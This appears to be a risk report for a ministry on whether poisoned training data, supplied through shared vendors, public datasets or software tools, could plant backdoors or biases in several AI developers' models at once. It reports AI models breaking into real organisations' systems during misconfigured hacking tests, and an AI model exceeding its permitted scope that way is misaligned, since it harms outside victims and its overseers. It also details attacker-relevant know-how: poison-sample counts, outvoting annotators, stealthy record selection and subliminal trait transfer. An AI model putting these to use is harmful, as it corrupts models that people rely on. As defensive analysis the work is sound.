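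In this last route, a capable teacher agent visits the page while collecting examples and follows the hidden instructions. Its trace goes into the training data with the others, and the student agent learns to take the same action when it encounters the trigger. The attacker can do this without access to the developer's dataset.

A tampered environment produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000 in a test with customer-service tools, and 1,242 out of 54,000 in a test of web browsing. The student agents had 3 to 8 billion parameters. All three routes worked, and a small number of poisoned traces was enough to make an agent send confidential user information to the attacker more than 80% of the time. The agents still completed their ordinary tasks, so a developer who measured only task success would have seen no sign of the attack.

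This kind of backdoor is a greater risk to the ministry if it uses agents to read documents from outside. With a chatbot, an official normally types the prompt, but an agent that processes grant applications reads whatever the applicants send. Any applicant who knew the trigger could include it in a form.

### Share or count?

Many of these studies report the percentage of data that the attacker altered. Using a percentage matters little for a dataset of 10,000 items, where 1% is 100. In a dataset of a million, 1% is 10,000 items, far more than an attacker could easily supply. But if an attack's success depends only on the number of altered items, 100 might still be enough in the larger dataset.

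The best evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

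Fine-tuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total, the backdoor passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 altered examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests, and fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of altered examples:

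success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 altered examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the raw results also show that dataset size has little effect. This is probably because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learns about it from the altered ones.

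Guo and colleagues found the same for RLVR, where a fixed number of altered problems worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes. *Thought-Transfer* doesn't show whether the number or the proportion matters, because its 10 traces out of 1,000 and 200 out of 20,000 are both 1%.

Rando and Tramèr had reached the opposite conclusion for RLHF. They poisoned 3% of the data and ran the reinforcement learning stage twice, so the model saw more poisoned prompts in total than in a single run at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker, which suggested to them that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the total number of poisoned prompts seen. But the second run repeated the same prompts, and a model may learn less from seeing one example twice than from seeing two different ones.

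Wu and colleagues' results support that explanation. In one task, 100 altered examples from an independent dataset gave a success rate of at least 99%. When the researchers instead built the training data by repeating or rewording a much smaller set, 200 altered examples gave a rate of less than 8%. The difference may come from the narrower range of examples, so the number of altered examples can also be misleading.

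The number of altered examples needed also depends on the training settings. In one set of runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) raised the number from 20 to 90. The number is therefore near-constant only for a given way of training, and an attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't be sure how many examples to supply.

Another limitation of the Llama experiment is that Souly and colleagues included exactly one normal refusal for every altered example and enlarged the dataset with harmless questions and answers. Their results show that harmless data doesn't dilute the poison much, but a real developer with a bigger dataset would probably have more refusals too, and those might do more to counter the poison. The German experiment is less open to this objection because every clean example in it showed the model replying in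 English.

For supervised fine-tuning, then, the number of tampered examples is a better guide to whether an attack will work than their share of the dataset, so a large dataset offers little protection. A small vendor that supplies 0.1% of a million examples still supplies 1,000, several times what most of these attacks needed. Whether the same holds for preference data remains open. Souly and colleagues didn't test it, and in RLHF the share of triggered prompts may matter because it determines how often the assistant can practise the planted behaviour.

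### What later training removes

Developers rarely stop after one stage of training, so a backdoor usually has to survive more training. In results so far, the effect of this further training on backdoors has ranged from complete removal to almost none.

| Where the backdoor was planted | Model | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example refusals | Qwen3 1.7B | DPO on clean harmlessness comparisons | Over 90% | 0% |
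| Example answers, switching to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 German questions answered in English | Over 80% | Under 30% |
| Reasoning traces, advertisement | Qwen2.5-14B | A clean reasoning set of equal size | 81% | 80% |
| Reasoning traces, advertisement | Qwen2.5-3B | DPO on 10,000 mathematics comparisons, twice over | 60% | 51% |

The backdoors disappeared or weakened most when the later training dealt with the same behaviour. Harmlessness comparisons train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the first backdoor undermined. Mathematics comparisons are unrelated to recommending textbooks or VPNs. Even the modest fall in the last row may partly reflect general damage, because the model's score on a mathematics benchmark also dropped, from 64% to 51%.

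An earlier study of poisoned pretraining data fits this pattern. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not.

The amount of later training also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the altered examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, even though none of those harmless examples showed a refusal. Chaudhari and colleagues' clean reasoning set had only about 1,000 examples, so their advertisement might not have survived longer training on clean data.

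This suggests that the backdoors researchers study most are the ones developers are most likely to remove by accident, because every major developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor that made a model favour one supplier of accounting software would be more likely to survive, since few developers are likely to train specifically against that.

It is harder to tell whether clean training erases a backdoor or only hides it. Sanderson and colleagues believe it only hides it, because poisoned examples that seemed harmless after clean DPO became dangerous again when the preference data was poisoned too. But the model trained on poisoned preference data never went through clean DPO, so there was no hidden backdoor to revive. They also trained a model on poisoned refusals, then clean DPO, then RLHF with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor didn't come back, which suggests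 that the clean stage had removed most of it.

Reinforcement learning on tasks may do less than preference tuning to remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained their poisoned agents further with GRPO, rewarding them for completing tasks. The agents got better at ordinary work but kept the backdoor. This could be because an agent can leak data and still finish its task, in which case the reward doesn't penalize the leak. Developers that skip preference tuning for their agents may be skipping the stage that removed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, although nobody has compared the two methods directly.

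Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers deliberately trained backdoors into Claude models, and these were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned privately before answering. Because the researchers had full control of the training, the study shows that a well-established backdoor can last. It does not show that an outsider could plant one with a few hundred examples.

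### From small models to production systems

The largest model in these post-training experiments had 14 billion parameters, leaving aside the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Leading models are probably much larger, but there is little sign that size protects them. In *Thought-Transfer*, larger models learned the planted behaviour more readily, and in Sanderson and colleagues' RLHF experiments, only the smallest model resisted. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

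A bigger limitation is that most of the studies plant a backdoor and then apply only one more stage of training, or none. A production model goes through several rounds of training with data from many sources, and its developer may filter the data and discard versions that behave oddly. Rando and Tramèr assumed there were no such checks. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments come closest to a commercial system, but the altered examples came after OpenAI had finished its post-training, so their effects didn't have to survive it.

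Researchers can also adjust an attack until it works, while an outsider might get one chance and never see the developer's training settings. But an outsider who isn't sure whether 100 examples are enough can try to supply 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training, and none of the other studies tested an attack on a developer's production pipeline.

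## How outsiders could enter annotation work, and what known incidents show

The researchers in those experiments could alter the data directly. An outsider first has to get altered examples into something that a developer buys, downloads or runs. How much harm they can do depends on which of four levels of access they reach:

| Who the attacker is or controls | What they can read | What they can change |
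|---|---|---|
| One annotator account | One project's instructions and the tasks sent to that account | That account's answers and rankings |
| A group of accounts | The same, sometimes for several projects | Enough rankings to outvote honest annotators on some tasks |
| A vendor's staff or systems | Several developers' instructions and any data the vendor stores | Finished datasets, graders and training environments before delivery |
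| The maintainer of a public dataset or software tool | For a dataset, nothing private; for a tool, potentially anything on the machines that run it | The copy that everyone downloads next |

A single account matters most when the annotator writes example answers. About 100 altered answers were enough in several of the fine-tuning experiments, and an annotator writing ten a day could produce that many in two working weeks. They would still need suitable tasks, and reviewers would have to miss the changes.

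Rankings are harder to corrupt from one account, because a vendor can send the same comparison to several annotators and keep the majority choice. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair of answers, and an attacker controls a share *f* of the accounts. The attacker then holds at least two of the three votes with probability

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³

With 5% of the accounts, the attacker decides about 0.7% of comparisons. With 20%, the attacker decides about 10%, so four times as many accounts give 14 times as much control. In a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, 0.7% is about 300 comparisons. That is more than the 212 that corrupted their reward model, but far fewer than the roughly 2,100 needed to change the assistant. This assumes that the prompts already contain the trigger.

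Voting among annotators does not protect against someone inside the vendor's systems, who can edit a dataset after annotators have voted and reviewers have approved it. A large vendor may also hold data for several developers at once. The maintainer of a popular dataset or tool can reach even more developers, including those that do not buy from vendors.

### The trade in annotator accounts

Vendors check annotators' identities, but people buy and rent accounts that have already passed the checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of this trade, which mainly involved accounts on Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns much more than one registered in Kenya or India. Some owners let a worker abroad use their account and split the pay.

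The reporters tested the market for accounts in three ways. First, they posed as a Spanish resident and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an Outlier account in their name. He said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't test that check, which is the most important one. Next, they paid $100 for a verified account, but the seller demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Finally, they posed as an account owner looking for workers. Six people in Kenya replied, and two of them showed images of work they had apparently done on Canadian and Italian accounts.

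These images are the best evidence that people get past the checks, since the sellers' claims are unreliable. The checks do catch some people. One man who said he ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

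Business Insider found a larger version of the same trade, with at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider raised the matter. Meta also owns part of Scale, whose Outlier accounts were among those on sale.

False identities can also get people through ordinary hiring, where the checks are usually stricter than on a platform that signs up workers automatically. The security company Nisos tracked a North Korean cell of 22 operatives who applied for remote jobs at American companies, mostly in technology, between December 2024 and September 2025. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* puts the number of applications at more than 170,000 in its summary and at least 166,893 in its detailed count. The cell received at least 76 job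 offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. Most job applications fail for ordinary reasons, so that ratio doesn't show how often the identity checks worked.

The operatives used real Americans' identities, gave one another references and paid people in the United States to help. Some passed the work on to someone else, so an employer could have one person in its records, a second in its video meetings and a third doing the job. Each operative managed one to four of these identities, which would amount to a small group of accounts on an annotation platform.

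Both investigations documented fraud for income, and neither linked it to altered training data. Nisos concluded with high confidence that the cell was raising money for the North Korean government. The cell avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have exposed it, and Nisos did not name any data vendor among its employers. Workers who rent Outlier accounts also have a reason to do acceptable work, because poor work gets accounts suspended, as one of them told the reporters. Careless work produces scattered errors, whereas a backdoor needs many examples that all teach the same thing.

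These cases matter to the ministry because a vendor may not know who wrote its data. The vendor's records would look the same if someone with a different motive had rented the same accounts.

### How the Mercor breach happened

In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor had installed. Mercor reportedly serves more of the leading developers than almost any other vendor. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in the same format. It gets nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed.

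The attack began when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their release process, and they believe the attackers used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public store for Python software, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and that PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes later. These versions searched any machine that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers. Systems that automatically took the newest version were exposed, but those fixed to an earlier version were safe.

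Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the intruder reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. Mercor was the first company to confirm publicly that the TeamPCP campaign had hit it, and called itself one of thousands affected.

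The amount of stolen data is much less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken about four terabytes, made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor didn't immediately respond when Smalley asked about the gang's claims for *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The four-terabyte figure comes from the hackers and from court filings, though The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) treats it as established.

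If the breakdown is right, almost three-quarters of the stolen data was material people use to prove their identity. The account trade depends on this material, so a theft from one vendor could make it easier to open false accounts at another. A lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. In its closing statement of 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and that there was no evidence of fraudulent use. Both descriptions could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

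### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Google was reportedly assessing the breach, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

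Meta later said that it had ended its relationship with Mercor, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor said in its closing statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Mercor left out Meta. Either way, the breach doesn't seem to have driven the other large developers away from their shared vendor.

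The developers' main worry, as when Meta bought its stake in Scale, was that competitors would learn their secrets. Mercor said the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Lapsus$'s breakdown doesn't list customers' datasets either, although unconfirmed reports at the time said some had leaked.

### What altering the data would have required

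Copying a dataset does not change it, so models trained on it afterwards behave no differently. The intruder in the Mercor breach would have needed several more things to compromise multiple developers' models at once.

To tamper with training data, the intruder would have needed permission to change files, and Mercor has confirmed only that the intruder accessed some systems and downloaded data. The intruder would also have had to find training data that Mercor had not yet delivered, or find a way into a customer's own platform. The theft was limited because some data never passes through Mercor's systems, and this would have limited tampering too.

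The intruder would then have had to get enough changes past the customer's checks to affect the model after the rest of its training. To affect two developers, they would have had to find a component that both were going to receive, such as an off-the-shelf dataset, or repeat the work in each developer's project.

Someone who plants a backdoor also wants nobody to inspect the data, whereas Lapsus$ advertised the break-in and drew investigators to it. An extortion gang has little to gain from quietly changing labels. But stolen instructions and grading rules would help a later attacker write altered examples that looked normal, so a theft can make later tampering easier.

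Comparing files with a trusted original is the most direct way to find out whether anyone changed them. LiteLLM's developers audited 20 earlier releases on PyPI by comparing their contents with the original source code. A vendor could do the same with its datasets if it had a trustworthy copy from before the break-in. In its closing statement, Mercor described what the intruder took but did not mention whether anyone had checked the training data for changes. Its customers' reported investigations also concerned exposure. The public evidence therefore points to theft but does not rule out tampering.

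LiteLLM itself could have been a more direct way to tamper with training data. It passes requests to AI models and returns their answers, so a malicious version could in principle change answers that a company was collecting for training. The March versions were built to steal credentials, and PyPI removed them after 40 minutes, so they would have had little time to alter answers, but a change that was harder to notice might have lasted much longer.

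### One test vendor, three developers

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed failures caused by one mistake at a shared supplier, Irregular, a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI models. In a "capture the flag" test, a model has to retrieve hidden information from another machine on a simulated network. In Anthropic's tests, the model was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

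Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The cases occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, and four of the six hit the same organisation, according to the passages Willison (2026) quotes. In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and instead attacked a real company it found on the internet. In another case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it.

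OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had broken into a website that shared a name with the target in Irregular's exercise. Meta confirmed an incident in the first week of August. An Irregular spokesperson called the incidents at the three developers "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Martin treats OpenAI's earlier breach of Hugging Face as separate because the models there broke out of an isolated test environment by themselves.

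This was a common-mode failure through a shared supplier. In the first section's terms, the open internet connection was the root cause and the three developers' use of Irregular was the coupling factor. Training their models separately did not protect the companies, because the fault was in the environment.

Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the fault until Anthropic began its review in the week of 23 July, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed its own breakout. Its first search missed another set of tests with internet access and a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found both in August while collecting transcripts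 to share with the evaluation group METR.

If models can attack real companies for three months before the developer or its vendor notices, a small change to a dataset could probably go unnoticed for at least as long. The comparison is limited because the open connection was an accident and did its damage during testing, so it didn't change what any model had learned. The same fault in a training environment could have been worse, because reinforcement learning might have rewarded a model for breaking into real systems, though none of the three developers has reported this happening.

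Three developers are known to have had incidents, but without a list of Irregular's other clients, outsiders can't tell whether those three are most of its clients or only a few. The case therefore doesn't show how often a fault at a shared vendor reaches its customers, and it shouldn't be used to estimate beta.

### Sabotage and espionage

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone deliberately altering labels at a major developer. In the best-known admitted case of training sabotage, ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied reports of much greater damage and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The intern had direct access to the company's training systems, which an annotator would not have, and the sabotage affected only one developer.

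None of these incidents is a confirmed case of label tampering, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A backdoor that works as intended leaves ordinary answers unchanged, so a developer has no obvious reason to look for one. A developer that found altered labels might also prefer to remove them quietly. Anthropic's three incidents in Irregular's tests had outside victims, yet Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its test records. Altered labels might have no outside victim until someone uses the backdoor's trigger.

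States have the means and patience for this kind of work, and some already attack shared software. A week after the LiteLLM attack, someone published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Security researchers at Google and Elastic linked them to a suspected North Korean group, according to Hartman. It is still unknown how the group obtained the maintainer's publishing credential. The credential may have been among those TeamPCP had stolen, in which case a criminal campaign helped a state compromise a second tool.

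Developers who talk about espionage mostly mean theft. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and thought they might be succeeding. The security standard that Anthropic first applied to a model in May 2025 was meant to stop most thieves from copying its models, but it explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, including those that work through compromised insiders.

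## Estimating whether one compromise would reach several developers

For one act of tampering to change several developers' models, five things have to happen:

1. The altered items get into a channel that at least two of the developers use.
2. They pass the checks of the vendor or maintainer who runs that channel.
3. Enough of them pass each developer's own filtering.
4. Their effect survives the rest of each developer's training.
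5. The effect is similar in each model.

The first two steps have to happen only once, however many developers use the channel, but the last three have to happen separately at each developer. Researchers have tested most of these steps, usually one at a time and on one model, so nobody knows how often all of them would succeed in sequence.

### What sharing does to the odds

Let *c* be the chance that the altered items get into the channel and past its checks, and *s* the chance that they then get through the other three steps at one developer. If the outcome at one developer has no bearing on the others, then

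P(all *k* models affected) = *c* × *s*ᵏ

An attacker who had to break in separately at each developer, with the same chance each time, would have to succeed at the first two steps *k* times instead of once:

P(all *k* models affected) = (*c* × *s*)ᵏ

If *c* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.3, the probability of compromising all three of the ministry's models is 0.00135 (about 1 in 740) through the shared channel and 0.0000034 (about 1 in 300,000) through separate break-ins. Nobody has measured *c* or *s*, so these values only illustrate the arithmetic. The attacker needs only two of the three models to defeat a majority vote. The probability of compromising at least two is 0.0108 through the shared channel and 0.00067 through separate break-ins.

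Sharing leaves the average number of affected models at 0.045 but makes it more likely that several are affected together. A ministry that used a single model would therefore have no reason to mind that its developer shared a vendor, but one that compares three models gets less protection from the comparison. If it found planted behaviour in one of them, the chance that a given second model had it too would be 30% with the shared channel and 1.5% without.

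The formula for the shared channel still assumes that the developers' defences are independent, but two developers that screen data with the same model will tend to miss the same items. Boisvert and colleagues ran their directly poisoned agent traces through four off-the-shelf screening models, and each flagged fewer than 8% of them. If all the developers relied solely on the same filter, items that got past it at one developer would get past it at all of them, and the joint probability would rise to *c* × *s*, or 0.015.

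Similar training methods can have much the same effect without a shared filter. Suppose half of all attacks plant something that every developer trains against, so *s* is 0.05, and the other half plant something that none of them does, so *s* is 0.55. The average *s* is still 0.3, but the joint probability is about three times as high as with unrelated defences.

| Illustrative case | All three models affected | At least two affected |
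|---|---|---|
| Separate break-ins | 0.0000034 | 0.00067 |
| Shared channel, unrelated defences | 0.00135 | 0.0108 |
| Shared channel, similar training | 0.0042 | 0.0146 |
| Shared channel, one filter decides everything | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The beta-factor model corresponds to the last row, where a common cause hits every unit. With these numbers, sharing the channel causes most of the damage to a majority vote, and similar defences add fairly little. Similar defences would matter more if developers were better at stopping attacks. With *s* at 0.05, one common filter would raise the chance of affecting at least two models from 0.0004 to 0.0025.

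The figures for separate break-ins are probably too low, because an attacker skilled enough to get into one developer's supply chain would have a better than average chance of getting into the next. The advantage of a shared channel is therefore likely to be smaller than it appears in the table.

### How much work it takes, and whose models it reaches

Altering 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model. In a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, that is 500 pairs, which would take one annotator about 83 hours at ten minutes each, or just over two working weeks. Their assistant changed when 5% of the comparisons were altered. That would be 5,000 pairs, or about five months of full-time work at the same rate.

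If three randomly chosen annotators judge every pair and the majority decides, the attack takes about 25 times as much work. An attacker needs to make about 4.1% of all the judgements to control half a percent of the outcomes, which is roughly 12,400 judgements and 2,070 hours. One person could still do this in a year, but a single account that did 4% of a large project would be conspicuous.

Even then, the work might reach only one developer, because an annotator usually works on one client's project. Joining a competitor's project would take another 83 hours and another set of checks, so it would be a separate attack.

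The same 83 hours could affect several developers if the vendor puts the labels into a product it sells more than once, or if the client publishes them, as Nvidia did with the ratings that Skywork later used. A developer could also use the labels to build a reward model that others adopt. The annotator would have little control over any of this and might not know which client the work was for.

Let *r* be the chance that a developer receives the altered part, so that each *s* in the formula becomes *r* × *s*. If *r* is 0.2, the chance of affecting at least two of three models drops from 0.0108 to about 0.0005, slightly below the chance with separate break-ins. A shared vendor that mostly does custom work may therefore add almost nothing to the risk of joint compromise, while one that resells a standard product could multiply that risk.

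Buyers may also use different amounts of the same file. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test, 40 altered traces had no effect, while the attack worked 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. If a vendor sold a file containing 200 altered traces, a developer that sampled half of it would train on about 100 and probably acquire the backdoor, while one that sampled a quarter would train on about 50 and probably wouldn't. The threshold would differ with other training settings, but a sharp threshold makes it less likely that one file affects every buyer.

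### Whether a planted trait passes between different base models

Models trained on the same altered file all learn from it directly, so differences between their base models matter only if they change how the models respond to the file. Ordinary backdoors seem to work in many base models. Wu and colleagues planted backdoors in both Qwen and Gemma that worked at least 90% of the time, even when they had a model write new training examples from the poisoned ones and then removed any that closely resembled the benchmark.

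It is harder to tell what happens when a trait has to pass through a teacher model. In one 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. They called this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

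In their experiments, this worked when the teacher and student had the same base model but generally not when the bases differed. Their explanation is that a trait is a small change in the teacher's internal numbers. When a student that starts from the same numbers is trained to imitate the teacher, even on an unrelated subject, its numbers tend to move in the same direction. This doesn't apply to a student with a different base, because it starts from different numbers. If this held generally, developers with their own base models would be fairly safe from one another's hidden traits.

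Some later work suggests the effect is even more limited. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues report that a student model picked up a preference for wolves only if its standing instructions were the same in testing as in training. It named wolves 50% of the time with matching instructions and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why transfer between models is weaker: the signal relies partly on features specific to one model.

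But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained a whole model, and also between models with different bases. They used small open models and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
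|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it helps a great deal. The larger effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after enough training to damage the student model's language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

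Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A developer can train this way if it has a copy of the teacher, as with an open-weight model, but not if it has only collected a closed model's answers.

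Ordinary text may also pass on more of a bias than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday requests while instructed to favour a particular person, country or religion. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to it. Training on the remaining answers still shifted other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Ai2's OLMo 2. The table shows how often three further models named the planted favourite when asked for their favourite, which models trained on clean answers never did.

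| Planted favourite | Gemma 4 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 6% | 74% | 96% |
| Catholicism | 38% | 40% | 12% |

The strength varied widely between models. If the three models' answers were otherwise independent, at least two would still name Reagan about 73% of the time, so a ministry that took the majority answer would usually get Reagan despite the one resistant model. For Catholicism, the figure is about 21%. In both cases, a ministry that looked at all three answers would see a dissenting one more often than not.

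This method needs far more altered data than a backdoor with a trigger. In the main experiments, all the answers came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, with 2,000 altered answers out of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggered backdoors, perhaps because clean data can easily dilute a general bias. Altering 40% of a 100,000-item dataset at ten minutes an item would take one annotator more than three years of full-time work, but a biased teacher model that writes the whole dataset would alter that much without extra effort.

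An attacker might only need to select existing records, without writing any. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) chose records from ordinary preference datasets that each leaned slightly towards a hidden behaviour. If each record pushed a model 0.05 units in one direction on average, with a random scatter of 1 unit, 100 records would give a total push of 5 and a scatter of about 10, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With 25,000 records, the push would be 1,250 and the scatter only about 158.

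In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this approach to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Ai2's public Tulu 2.5 preference data. DPO on one selection made all five models tested more sycophantic, and DPO on another made all five more willing to give harmful answers. The models came from four developers or families. Because every record was genuine, comparing the selection with the original dataset would reveal only that some records were missing. Anyone who publishes a "best of" version of a large dataset could select records this way.

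The same trait may affect each student model differently. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour could raise a student's preference for a different colour, and that these effects formed clusters. In *Phantom Transfer*, models trained on the pro-Catholic data also named related faiths. If three models leaned towards different but related answers, the ministry would see disagreement, although all three might have moved away from the correct answer.

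Lecture notes from MIT describe these effects as strengthening a model's existing tendencies rather than teaching it something new. If that is right, a teacher model is more likely to pass on a general bias than an invented fact. Using a different base model offers some protection, but the evidence no longer supports assuming that it prevents the transfer.

### The case for and against a joint compromise

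The most direct reason to worry is that several AI developers appear to buy from the same vendors. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes itself as the primary vendor of agent data to the leading labs. Mercor has an interest in saying so, but the reported client lists are consistent with the claim. Vendors also sell a standard product. According to Epoch AI, they often sell an environment together with its tasks and graders, and often deliver it as a container, a package of software that runs the same way on any machine. If someone altered the grader in a package, two developers that bought it would both get the altered version.

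*Why Frontier Labs Outsource RL Environments*, a blog post by Invisible Technologies, which sells such environments, gives the example of OpenAI and a rival training on the same fund accounting environment. Invisible benefits if buyers pay extra for exclusivity, but the example makes sense only if competitors sometimes buy the same environment.

A small number of altered examples in a shared file can be enough to compromise a model trained on it, and developers use similar training methods, so their models may respond to those examples in similar ways. If the altered data also raises benchmark scores, as Wu and colleagues' data did, several teams might choose the same dataset even if no vendor promotes it.

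On the other hand, much of what developers buy is made to order, and a joint attack fails if only one developer receives the altered items. Having several annotators label the same items makes it harder for any one of them to corrupt the data, and both vendors and buyers test what they receive. Developers also do a lot of training after any one purchase. Clean preference training, whether by DPO or RLHF, nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor in all four models they tested. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied whether an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data.

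Developers can also drop a shared vendor quickly when they see a problem. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that several dropped Scale after Meta's purchase. But that purchase was public, and developers would have no reason to leave a vendor over a backdoor they hadn't detected.

Taking the best result for each step from a different paper can easily overstate both cases. The attack that needs the fewest examples may not survive later training, and the one that escapes filters may need too much data.

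| Kind of tampering | Amount altered | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that unlocks harmful answers | About 100 examples | Cheap, works in many base models | Clean preference training can remove it |
| General bias from a teacher model | 40% or more of the dataset | Screening told exactly how the attack works flagged at most 6% | Effect varies greatly between models |
| Selection of genuine preference pairs | All 25,000 pairs selected | Every record is genuine | Developers must use the selection largely undiluted |
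| Backdoor in agent traces | About 100 of 4,000 traces | Survived further task training | Needs a trigger in what the agent reads |

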